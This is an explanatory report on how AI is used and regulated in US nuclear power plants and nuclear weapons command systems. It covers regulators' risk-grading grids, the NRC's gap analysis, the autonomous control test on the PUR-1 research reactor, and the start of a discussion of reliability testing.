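# AI in nuclear weapons command, nuclear power plants and their supply chains: managing the risks, and why regulators are cautious

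## Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and the present uses of AI

Civil nuclear power plants split uranium atoms in a reactor, use the heat to make steam, and generate electricity for sale. Armed forces hold nuclear weapons, along with the satellites, radars, command posts and radio links through which a government would learn of an attack and order a response. Organisations in both settings now use artificial intelligence (AI), and both are known for adopting it slowly. A power plant has an outside regulator that can refuse it permission to run, and much of the paperwork between them is public. Nuclear weapons systems have no outside regulator and most of their paperwork is not public, so a claim about one setting may not hold for the other.

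### Civil plants: who answers for safety

An organisation needs a licence to run a nuclear plant. The licence holder, called the licensee, is usually an electricity company and is legally responsible for the plant's safety. It can hire contractors and buy software, but it remains responsible if a supplier's pump fails or a supplier's AI model gives bad advice.

A nuclear plant's operator answers to the regulator, a public body that can grant a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in the United Kingdom the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and in Canada the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, writes safety standards that national regulators draw on and sends review teams to countries that invite them. It doesn't license plants and can't order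 one to close.

Regulators care most about safety functions, the tasks that must succeed to prevent or limit a release of radiation. These include shutting down the reactor, cooling the fuel and keeping radioactive material inside its barriers. The fuel still needs cooling after shutdown because it keeps producing heat once the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted because the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

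To show that such a task will succeed, the licensee needs a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term is mainly British; American licensees put much of the same material into a safety analysis report. For a cooling pump, the claim might be that it delivers a certain flow within a set number of seconds of a power failure. The evidence would be design calculations, factory tests, records of trial starts and a maintenance plan. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and a reviewer can challenge any part of it. An AI model that helps an engineer find the right page of a manual would need a very different case if it were also used to choose when to open a valve. Evidence that it searches the manual well would do almost nothing to show that it can operate the valve safely.

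The NRC itself uses AI to strengthen its review of complex licence applications, according to its web page *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that renamed AI in government communications. In the same month, the agency held a public workshop on its own uses of AI and on the regulatory and technical questions that AI raises across the nuclear sector.

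### Weapons: from warning to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support decision-making and carry orders to nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists describes the American version as a system of systems, with more than 250 separate programmes serving an arsenal of over 3,700 weapons. Its purpose, known as "always/never", is to ensure that the weapons are always available to the president or the president's lawful successor, and that nobody can ever use them without that authority.

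The first stage of nuclear command is warning. Satellites and radars detect a possible launch, and operators judge whether it is real and where it is heading. The next stage is decision support, in which officers give the president an assessment and a set of options that planners have mostly prepared in advance. If the president gives an order, the last stage is to send it to submarines, bombers and missile crews and let them confirm that it is genuine. All these stages depend on a great deal of maintenance, training and logistics, which US doctrine calls force management.

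How long the stages take depends on the crisis. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate, but only minutes if they mean to launch before the incoming missiles land ("launch on warning"). Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that it is hard to say where NC3 ends. The Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear ones.

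No independent regulator licenses any of this. In the United States, the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and builds the warheads, certify weapons and the equipment connected with them, so the certifiers work for the same government as the people who want the system. The checking can still be rigorous, and the "always/never" standard is in some ways stricter than anything a power plant has to meet, but outsiders can't read the safety argument and look for weaknesses. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists convened 30 specialists, including some from the executive branch and Congress, who knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3. The meeting was unclassified, so secret guidance may have existed.

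### What a learned component is

Ordinary software follows rules that a person wrote. A reactor's protection system, for example, might contain a rule that the control rods drop if pressure passes a set value. An engineer can read that rule, ask why that value was chosen, and test the system just above and just below it. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the American arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing one in 2024 for the US Space Force, to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Developers usually build such software by collecting many past examples, labelling each one, and running a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The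 resulting model can work better than any rule a person would have thought of, but it contains no written line such as "above this speed, report a missile". A reviewer can test the model on as many cases as time allows, but can't read it the way an engineer reads the pressure rule. The Federation of American Scientists notes that models of this kind can produce results their designers did not anticipate.

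Specialists use "AI" for software that learned its behaviour and also for older programs built wholly from written rules, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "classic AI". When an official announces that a nuclear system "uses AI", the official could mean either sort. The difference matters because the rules are difficult to read only in software that learned its behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are of the learned sort. They generate text, and they sometimes generate false statements as fluently as true ones.

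### Three meanings of procurement

AI reaches nuclear organisations largely through procurement, and people use that word for three separate things.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for an AI tool called the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that vendors must be able to obtain a facility security clearance and must assign staff with Top Secret clearances, but they demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment. A successful prototype may lead straight to a production contract with no further competition. This makes the prototype stage very important, because comparison with a rival product may not get another chance to reveal its weaknesses.

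Procurement can also mean using AI to buy something else. A power company's purchasing department might have a model compare bids for valves, read the suppliers' test certificates or draft the specification. The model isn't installed in the plant, but its errors could lead the company to install a bad valve.

The word also covers the contracts that govern how a buyer may use AI. A contract can forbid certain uses and specify whether the supplier may alter the model after delivery and who keeps the records when something goes wrong. The question of later alteration comes up far more often with a model that the supplier updates every few months than with a steel valve.

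### What US plants use in late 2026

American nuclear plants now use AI widely, mainly for paperwork. Almost all of the country's 94 operating reactors can now use AI in their work and most have begun to, according to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an October 2026 article surveying the field in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Nuclearn, one of the AI suppliers, says it has more than 65 American partner companies, including plant operators and the reactor developer NuScale Power.

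The most widely available product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Its maker, Atomic Canyon (2026), announced in August that it was available to any commercial plant that belongs to three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators share lessons from incidents; the research institute EPRI; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. So far, NIVA answers plain-language questions from industry documents, citing the source records, and searches the industry's records of past incidents by meaning, so an engineer can find an old report without knowing its exact words. A function to guide staff through troubleshooting is in development, with a pilot due before the end of the year. That function deserves more attention than the search functions, because advice on how to fix a fault affects equipment much more directly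 than a list of documents does.

Atomic Canyon built the system from 53 million pages of public NRC documents and trained its models on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Pilots ran for six months. Constellation Energy, which generates about a third of US nuclear power, was among the first users. Atomic Canyon said in its launch announcement that users already see benefits, but a vendor would be expected to say this.

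Plants also use AI to draft reports to government agencies and to sort the defect reports that staff file. All of these functions work on text, and none has access to plant controls. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, says in the Russian summary that decisions about running a reactor are high-stakes and strictly regulated, and that people will remain involved in them for the foreseeable future. He told Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), that the aim is to help workers do more, not replace them.

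Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of Nuclearn, gives two reasons in the same summary why such a cautious industry is adopting AI now. Data centres want electricity, which has revived interest in nuclear power, and plants have the kind of regulatory, administrative and maintenance work that language models are suited to. Experienced staff are also retiring and taking their knowledge with them. The link with data centres worries some critics. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, observe that AI laboratories are investing directly in the nuclear companies that are to power their data centres. They argue that this may create conflicts of interest and weaken the standards of competence and safety culture that the industry expects of licensees. Their argument doesn't depend on showing that anyone has cut corners, because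 a licensee whose investor also sells AI has an additional reason to adopt it.

AI is used more in designing and licensing new nuclear plants than in running old ones. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Gates said on a site tour in October that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate the reactor, told the paper that his team drafts regulatory and safety documents with AI. He estimates that AI gets the work "between 70 and 90%" of the way, after which an expert has to examine it and remains responsible for it. His figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show how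 easily an expert can find the errors in a mostly correct draft.

A University of Wyoming project uses a language model to link existing programs that simulate how heat moves through nuclear fuel. The model passes data between the programs and catches common errors, while the programs still do the physics calculations. In April 2026 the American Nuclear Society reported a more ambitious trial, in which the Department of Energy used a tool from the company Everstar to generate a whole chapter of an NRC licence application as a proof of concept.

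AI control of the reactor itself is only planned so far. Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia have announced a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025, a Department of Energy scientist described a larger vision, unlike anything in today's fleet, in which reactors power AI and AI shapes nuclear energy in turn. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* interpreted this to mean that AI could replace people in power plants. That is hard to reconcile with Lauderdale's assurance about helping workers, though the two men may be talking about different decades.

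### What is known about AI in NC3

Experts disagree about whether AI is already used in nuclear weapons systems. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop agreed that it is, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Seven months later, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems.

The contradiction is probably partly about how AI is defined. According to the workshop's summary, the United States uses classic, rule-based AI, for instance to fuse data from several command centres for early warning, and is "likely exploring" machine learning. Someone who uses the term AI only for learned components could accept all of that and still see no AI in NC3. But definitions don't fully explain the contradiction, because according to a background paper for the same workshop, which uses "AI" to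 mean machine learning, US commands have for years used narrow AI tools on signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside the NC3 process.

Officials have spoken more boldly in 2026. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command, which operates the American nuclear forces. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes his statement to a House subcommittee in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", but that mission extends well beyond NC3. In an interview with the news site DefenseScoop, carried in Spanish in Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*, Correll and the head of US Transportation Command described AI that speeds up route planning and equipment management. Correll added that it lets his staff "accelerate decision cycles" faster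 than adversaries can. Although he presented speed as an advantage there, in August he told an intelligence conference that adversaries' AI may shorten the time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026). In these statements, the officials did not say whether a machine-learning component is part of the chain from warning to order.

The public evidence comes closest to that chain in early warning. Agahi, writing in November 2026 for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the existing systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data. The Northrop Grumman software would help operators discard false tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit's threat engine would do far more, combining video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into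 one picture and showing users new data within five seconds, preferably two. Military Times, in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), quotes the solicitation as asking for alerts with confidence scores that can feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The automated workflows would pass information from machine to machine with no person in between. The published terms do not place the engine inside NC3. But a missile warning that begins in a conventional system can reach a nuclear commander, and Shanahan worries most that leaders may not know AI had any part in it.

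A recent incident shows how this could happen, if the account is right. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* reports that in spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear-weapons components, and that US forces came close to boarding it. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. The Western Journal is a partisan outlet and its article gives few details, so the case is limited evidence. Still, the tool it describes was not part of NC3 or even of a targeting system.

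The public record on AI for decision support consists mostly of contracts. The US Air Force has awarded Rhombus Power a $200 million contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical account of this business. Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since predicting every day that a quiet border will stay quiet would produce a higher one. It is undisclosed whether any generative model contributes to nuclear planning, and the Federation of American Scientists could not establish this from public reporting.

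There is even less on the transmission of orders. Workshop participants thought that AI could help verify identities and signals. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, both military technology analysts, told War on the Rocks in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was going forward. Maintenance worries people least. Workshop participants saw little risk and some potential benefit in using AI for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also identifies opportunities in predictive maintenance, which uses software to estimate when a part will fail so that crews can replace it beforehand.

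Sources also disagree about how fast this is happening. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to put AI into both conventional systems and nuclear command. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on such uses, and his claim does not separate nuclear systems from conventional ones. For American nuclear systems alone, Scharre and Depp's description fits the evidence better. It is also consistent with the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, which judged much of the equipment too old to support AI in operations at all. That obstacle is temporary, because the United States is modernising NC3. Strategic Command is inviting companies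 and universities into an "NC3 Innovation Alliance" to help, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

Governments have publicly ruled out very little beyond letting a machine make the launch decision, which the United States and Russia both disavowed in reports to this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China and Russia have not disclosed what systems they have in service. This secrecy creates a further risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington and Beijing each assume that the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI to their own detriment, and in a crisis a government that knows nothing of its rival's system may assume the worst, that the warning sensors are wired directly to a launch mechanism.

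## Automation, autonomy and how regulators grade a use

A nuclear reactor's protection system can already drop the control rods and shut the reactor down without waiting for a person to approve. Regulators insist on this because an accident can develop faster than an operator can react. Yet they hesitate over AI that would only advise the operator. This looks inconsistent, since a machine that can stop a reactor on its own has far more power than one that can only make suggestions.

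### Rules that people wrote in advance

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) distinguish automation from autonomy in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). An automated system performs a specific task by following prescriptive rules that people set beforehand; the paper's example is the reactor protection system. Autonomy is a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service.

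On these definitions, a protection system has great power but almost no latitude, because an engineer can list every condition under which it will act. The three regulators write that operators can memorise its logic circuits and readily tell when one is not working as expected. Many AI systems are not this transparent, so the regulators worry less about a machine acting alone than about nobody being able to list beforehand what it would do.

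The distinction between automation and autonomy doesn't line up exactly with the one between written rules and learned components. Autonomy is possible without AI, and many AI systems only support a person's decision. Other systems are harder to classify, such as a neural network that reads a pump's vibration and stops the pump whenever its score passes 0.9. A vendor could reasonably call this automation, because the network has been frozen so that it no longer learns, and the threshold is a written rule. But the network will also score vibration patterns that nobody considered, which brings it close to the regulators' definition of autonomy. For safety purposes it seems wiser to treat it as autonomous, because a reviewer can tell from the threshold what happens at a given score, but not which scores a real pump will produce.

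The joint paper has little legal weight. Its disclaimer states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any future guidance or rules will go through each agency's normal process. If one of the three agencies accepts a use of AI, the others need not follow. A vendor who advertises a product as consistent with the paper is therefore not claiming to meet any standard that a regulator could enforce. The paper is still useful as a public account of how three experienced regulators think about AI.

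### Consequence and autonomy

Under safety classification, engineers sort a nuclear plant's functions by how much safety depends on them, and regulators set stricter requirements for designing, testing and documenting the equipment in higher classes. For software, the international standard IEC 60880 covers "category A" functions, which matter most to safety, and IEC 62138 covers categories B and C. The labels differ between countries, which can cause confusion. In American rules "safety-related" is the top class, while British engineers often use it for a middle class below "safety-critical".

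The three regulators sort uses of AI into four regions by how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They number the regions, and the names in this table describe what each one contains.

| | AI informs or assists a person | AI acts, with a supervisor or with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | High-stakes advice (region three), such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | High-stakes operation (region four), such as AI-optimised control and protection |
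| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Low-stakes advice (region one) | Low-stakes operation (region two) |

The regulators allow the most freedom when AI gives low-stakes advice. Low-stakes operation requires more upkeep, because the model's performance can degrade in service and people have less time to step in when it does. With high-stakes advice, a person can check the output before acting on it, and the regulators expect that check to be robust, since a missed error could significantly affect safety. In high-stakes operation there may be no time for a check, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain the damage when it doesn't.

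The line between high-stakes advice and high-stakes operation therefore depends on how much time a person has to verify the output. The regulators accept that in the highest region a person might be technically able to verify an output, but not within a reasonable period. If an operator has four seconds to press "accept", the operator formally makes the decision without anyone having verified the output. Such a system belongs with high-stakes operation, regardless of how its manual describes it.

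The grid produces no numbers, and the paper makes no claim about how to quantify the risk. According to the paper, no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. In the paper's assessment, a tool's classification will probably depend partly on whether it can introduce a fault into a system, whether it can miss an existing fault, and whether someone can verify its output by other means.

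Grading can also favour the use of AI. Workers handle some radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves fixed into its wall. An AI-guided machine doing this work might damage the cabinet, but the regulators suggest that this risk could be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. They are less encouraging about using AI where something simpler would do. Engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology because engineers can analyse its failures more fully, so replacing an adequate pressure switch with a machine-learning component is hard to justify in any region.

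### The maintenance tool that trips the reactor

The grid is harder to apply than it looks because a reviewer has to decide what counts as a significant failure. The three regulators illustrate the difficulty with an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine, which steam spins to generate electricity, to find maintenance work that the plant could safely reduce. The system has no connection to the reactor and performs no safety function, so a reviewer might well classify it as low-stakes advice.

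Suppose, however, that the plant drops an inspection on the system's recommendation, and the inspection had been preventing faults. The turbine starts to have unnecessary shutdowns, or "trips". Each time, the reactor trips too, because it has lost the machine that was using its steam. Every reactor trip is a demand on the safety systems, which will almost certainly work but could fail. Suppose, as an invented figure, that they fail once in 10,000 demands. If the number of trips rises from one a year to three, the expected rate of failure also triples, from one in 10,000 years to three in 10,000 years, even though the safety systems haven't changed.

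A reviewer therefore can't judge the significance of an AI failure from the software alone. Someone who knows the plant has to trace the effects of a wrong answer through the maintenance schedule, the turbine and the reactor. The regulators don't specify how far to trace them, and in principle the tracing could go on indefinitely. A sensible place to stop is where the error either weakens a safety function or makes the plant rely on it more often. By that test, the turbine tool affects safety, though less directly than a fault in the protection system would.

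### Failures that nobody notices

The turbine tool's mistake might also go unnoticed for months, and when the trips began, the staff might not connect them with an inspection they had stopped doing. The four regions do not address this problem separately. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) keeps the joint paper's two dimensions and adds the question of whether anyone would notice a failure. Adelard, a British safety consultancy within NCC Group, wrote the route map under contract for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, as research and not as the regulator's policy.

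Adelard rates autonomy separately, as a matter of relative risk:

| | Informative | Advisory | Limited control | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the AI act?** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Relative risk** | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Its other table combines the effect of a failure on safety functions with the difficulty of detecting that failure:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
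|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional monitoring equipment would easily catch it, or if it would be obvious to a person at the time or soon afterwards. It is undetectable if finding it would take in-depth analysis, or if the output is "plausible but wrong". In that case the failure will probably go unnoticed until it begins to harm other parts of the plant.

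For any use that affects safety, Adelard raises the rating by one step if a failure would be hidden, so an unnoticed error in a minor function gets the same rating as an obvious error in a major one. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but a reasonable one, because people and backup systems have a chance to respond only if the failure is obvious. The distinction matters especially for learned components. A broken thermometer often reads zero or disagrees with the one next to it, but a wrong torque setting from a language model looks just like a right one.

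Adelard says its tables need to be used with care. An advisory system rates "low" for autonomy but could still pose a high risk if it misleads operators during a critical operation. Neither table includes how often failures happen, because that may be hard to determine for a learned component and may change when someone updates the model. Adelard designed the ratings for the control and instrumentation systems that help run a plant, and they don't cover slower effects, such as staff losing skills they no longer practise.

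The weakest part is probably the column for systems with no effect on safety functions, where the rating stays low however hard the failures are to detect. That rating depends on the claim that the AI can't interfere with safety, for which Adelard requires a "tangible argument". The turbine tool would get a low rating if a reviewer accepted its maker's assurance that turbines are not safety equipment. If the reviewer counts the extra reactor trips, the tool has at least a minor effect, and because its failures are hard to detect, the rating rises to medium.

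Adelard lists AI that predicts when parts will need maintenance among the systems that pose minimal safety risk. Adelard has in mind software that prompts the plant to replace a part early. If the plant also keeps its normal maintenance schedule, a missed prediction leaves it no worse off than before. The turbine tool, however, removes work from the schedule, so its mistakes take away protection that the plant used to have. Two products could therefore deserve different grades even if they contain the same model, trained on the same data.

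Adelard proposes starting with simpler, less critical systems and learning from them. It recommends developing methods for systems up to "limited control" before tackling full autonomy. Its timetable puts the first acceptance of AI for low-integrity uses within one to five years, and critical uses, including AI-based systems in control rooms, in a phase lasting from three to ten years. Those dates depend on how much the industry wants such systems and how quickly the research progresses.

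### Do American rules leave room for AI?

An applicant with a well-graded use still needs rules under which a regulator can approve it. In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its own rules would allow for AI. The Southwest Research Institute wrote the resulting report for the agency, which covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and came out in October 2024. Regulations are binding, while the guides, which are usually more detailed, describe ways of complying that the agency's staff will accept.

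The institute found potential gaps in 71 of the guides, roughly one in seven, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025), a summary by the agency's senior data scientist, Matt Dennis. The institute sorted the gaps into eight categories, which the trade journal NEI Magazine explains. The most basic is "implied manual actions". A guide may mention an operator or technician doing a task only because its writers never imagined anything else doing it. If an AI system could do the task, it would be unclear whether the guide forbids this. The same problem affects guides on periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, the category with the most guides.

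Three more categories concern people. Guides on radiation safety imply, in line with the agency's own requirements, that only certified professionals may perform certain activities, but companies may want a language model to track the regulations and write the reports. Guides on control rooms describe how to keep the air breathable and the radiation low. If a plant ran with nobody in the room, these measures might mainly protect equipment. It is unclear whether operators of an AI-run plant should train only on the controls they still use, or whether the AI should have a switch for handing control back to them.

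The remaining three categories are more technical. The guides give too little help with judging calculations that use machine learning, and a plant may need additional tests of AI before it starts up. Guides on software for safety-related uses are adequate for AI, as they are for other software, but may need a supplement. The other five categories are mostly about who does the work, so opaque mathematics is only part of the regulatory problem with AI.

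The regulations present fewer obstacles. Most require that an action be completed but don't specify that a human must do it. NEI Magazine reports two exceptions, both involving calculations. Models of a reactor's emergency cooling and of how well its metal resists cracking must be based on physics. A machine-learning model that predicted cracking better than a physics-based one would still conflict with the wording of the regulation.

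Dennis concluded in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* that the regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". The NRC likewise calls its framework "generally sufficient". But Dennis added that it gets "a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable and interpretable enough to meet the standards.

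A flexible regulation lets an applicant propose a learned component but doesn't help the applicant prove that it works. For example, a rule that a valve must close within ten seconds of a signal permits any technology that can close it in time, but an applicant with too little evidence that theirs can will still fail. A regulator can therefore say that its regulations can accommodate AI and still refuse to approve it for a particular safety function, without contradicting itself.

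Flexibility also has a drawback for the companies that ask for it because, as Dennis acknowledges, without guidance both the applicant and the reviewer find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and the documentation of AI calculations, along with a pilot programme and a review of how other federal agencies handle AI. By September 2025 an NRC working group had concluded that different subject areas should get different kinds of document, from informal desk guides for staff to a possible general guide on AI. Its least preferred options included new binding rules, revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards and doing nothing. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that companies had asked for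 "sandboxes", in which they could work through safety-related uses with the agency.

### Placing the hard cases

Document search is the most common use of AI in American plants, and it seems to belong with low-stakes advice. A tool such as NIVA cites the records behind its answers, so an engineer can check the originals. This protects well against invented answers but less well against omissions. If the tool misses the one incident report that matters, the list of results looks complete, which is an undetectable failure in Adelard's sense. The low grade is still right for general searches, provided that engineers work from the original documents and have other ways to find them. That grade would be too low if an engineer relied on the tool's summary to plan the repair of an emergency cooling pump. The three regulators give help with maintaining a safety system as an example of high-stakes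 advice, so the same software would need much stricter checks for this use.

The same thing can happen when a company moves a model from one part of a plant to another. The three regulators describe a camera system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. Someone may be tempted to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions may differ from those its developers planned for. The old grade no longer applies there, even though the software is the same.

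An AI adviser in the control room is harder to grade. Adelard's autonomy table rates it low because it takes no action, and Adelard lists a chat-style assistant for operators among the minimal-risk systems. That may be fair for an assistant that retrieves a procedure during normal operation. During an accident, an adviser that recommends the wrong valve could have a significant effect on safety, and operators would find it hard to recognise a plausible recommendation as wrong. That combination gets the highest rating in Adelard's other table. The higher rating should prevail for any adviser that operators may consult in an emergency, since that is when they will most want its help and have least time to check it. On the regulators' grid, such an adviser is high-stakes advice at best, and it becomes high-stakes operation once events move too fast for operators to verify what it recommends.

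The regulators discuss a control-room adviser but don't assign it to a region. No specific standard covers one, so they would expect the plant's operator to start from existing standards for control rooms and software, find where these don't fit the AI, and deal with each gap. A conventional system could fill some of the gaps, and existing standards would apply to it in full.

AI control is still only a plan at power plants, but in July 2026 it was tested live on PUR-1, Purdue University's small research reactor in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a team adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho Falls by moving an auxiliary control rod, with nobody on site moving the rods by hand. The system linked computers in Idaho, the reactor and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Its task was to smooth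 out small fluctuations and hold the power steady.

Part of the system in the test had learned its behaviour, which headlines about "autonomous" control leave unclear. The team began with a digital control loop, a form of ordinary automation that usually compares the measured power with a target and moves the rod to close the gap. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, which is software that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a better score. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) confirms this order.

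The role of the learned model is less clear. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics and that it made the loop "further autonomous". This suggests that the model's output influenced the real rod, but the laboratory's announcement does not quantify that influence or compare the results with those of the ordinary loop. The first stage may also have included learned parts. Its commands passed through PUR-1's "digital twin", a computer model that exchanges data with the reactor in both directions as it runs. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that combines physics-based and machine-learning models.

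The test belongs in low-stakes operation, even though the three regulators name AI-optimised control as an example of high-stakes operation. PUR-1 produces only enough power to run about ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*. The software moved an auxiliary rod, a drift in power should show up on the instruments, and the reactor's own safety systems could override the software throughout. Nearly all of these reasons would be weaker for the same software on a large commercial reactor, where a control error could trip the plant or start a more serious sequence of events. The experiment is good evidence that remote control with a learned component can work on a forgiving reactor, but it does little to support using it on a less forgiving one.

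China's proposed Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES) doesn't fit in any single region. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented it at a Shanghai conference in July. She quotes China Daily, which describes five AI layers: a common data infrastructure, "physics-native world models", control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". Together they would cover a plant's life from design to operation and maintenance. This is a second-hand account of a proposal that has no published safety case. Zaremba also quotes a claim that ADANES "fundamentally changes the safety logic" of conventional reactors. That claim may have more to do with the accelerator than with the AI, because in an accelerator-driven reactor a particle beam supplies the neutrons that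 keep the reaction going, so switching off the beam stops it.

A regulator would have to grade each use in the proposal separately. AI that helps to design safety equipment counts as high-stakes advice, because engineers have time to check a design before anyone builds it, while AI that controls a working reactor counts as high-stakes operation. The "continuous evolution" layer could be the hardest to approve, if it means that the models keep changing in service. The three regulators point out that earlier confirmation of such a system's performance can quickly become obsolete. The accelerator might reduce the consequences of a control failure by providing a simple way to stop the reaction, but the fuel would still give off heat afterwards.

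The regulators designed their grid for civil facilities, so it applies to a missile-warning classifier only by analogy. Software like Northrop Grumman's, which would help operators discard false tracks, does not fire weapons, and a person interprets its output, so it is formally advisory. But a failure could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch or a missed attack, which puts it among the most significant failures imaginable. Which of the grid's high-stakes regions the software belongs in depends on how much time officers have. If they had days, they could compare its output with other evidence, and it would remain advice. Under launch on warning they have minutes, so for the grid's purposes the classifier is part of an operation.

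The placement also depends on what the software does with the tracks it rejects. An operator can disagree if the software only marks them as doubtful and leaves them on the screen. If it removes them, no operator reviews the decision, and the software has acted alone. Removing a real missile would be an undetectable failure with a significant effect, the worst combination in Adelard's table. Missile warning also has nothing like the safe state that Adelard relies on when it tolerates some AI failures that are hard to monitor. A reactor can be designed to shut down when its instruments give ambiguous readings, which usually means losing some electricity. A warning system has no such harmless default, because reporting a missile that isn't there and dismissing a real one can both lead to catastrophe.

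## How much reliability testing can prove

A reactor that fails to shut down or a warning system that misses a real missile could do great harm, so whoever approves the equipment needs to know how often to expect such a failure. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, engineers express this as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the equipment fails when it has to act. A shutdown system with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would fail, on average, in one of every 10,000 emergencies. Equipment that works continuously, such as an airliner's flight-control computer, has no separate demands to count, so engineers usually give it a failure rate per hour instead.

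### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a shutdown system fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes would take remarkable luck. To have confidence C that the failure probability is below p, engineers run enough tests that a system as bad as p would have only a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

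(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

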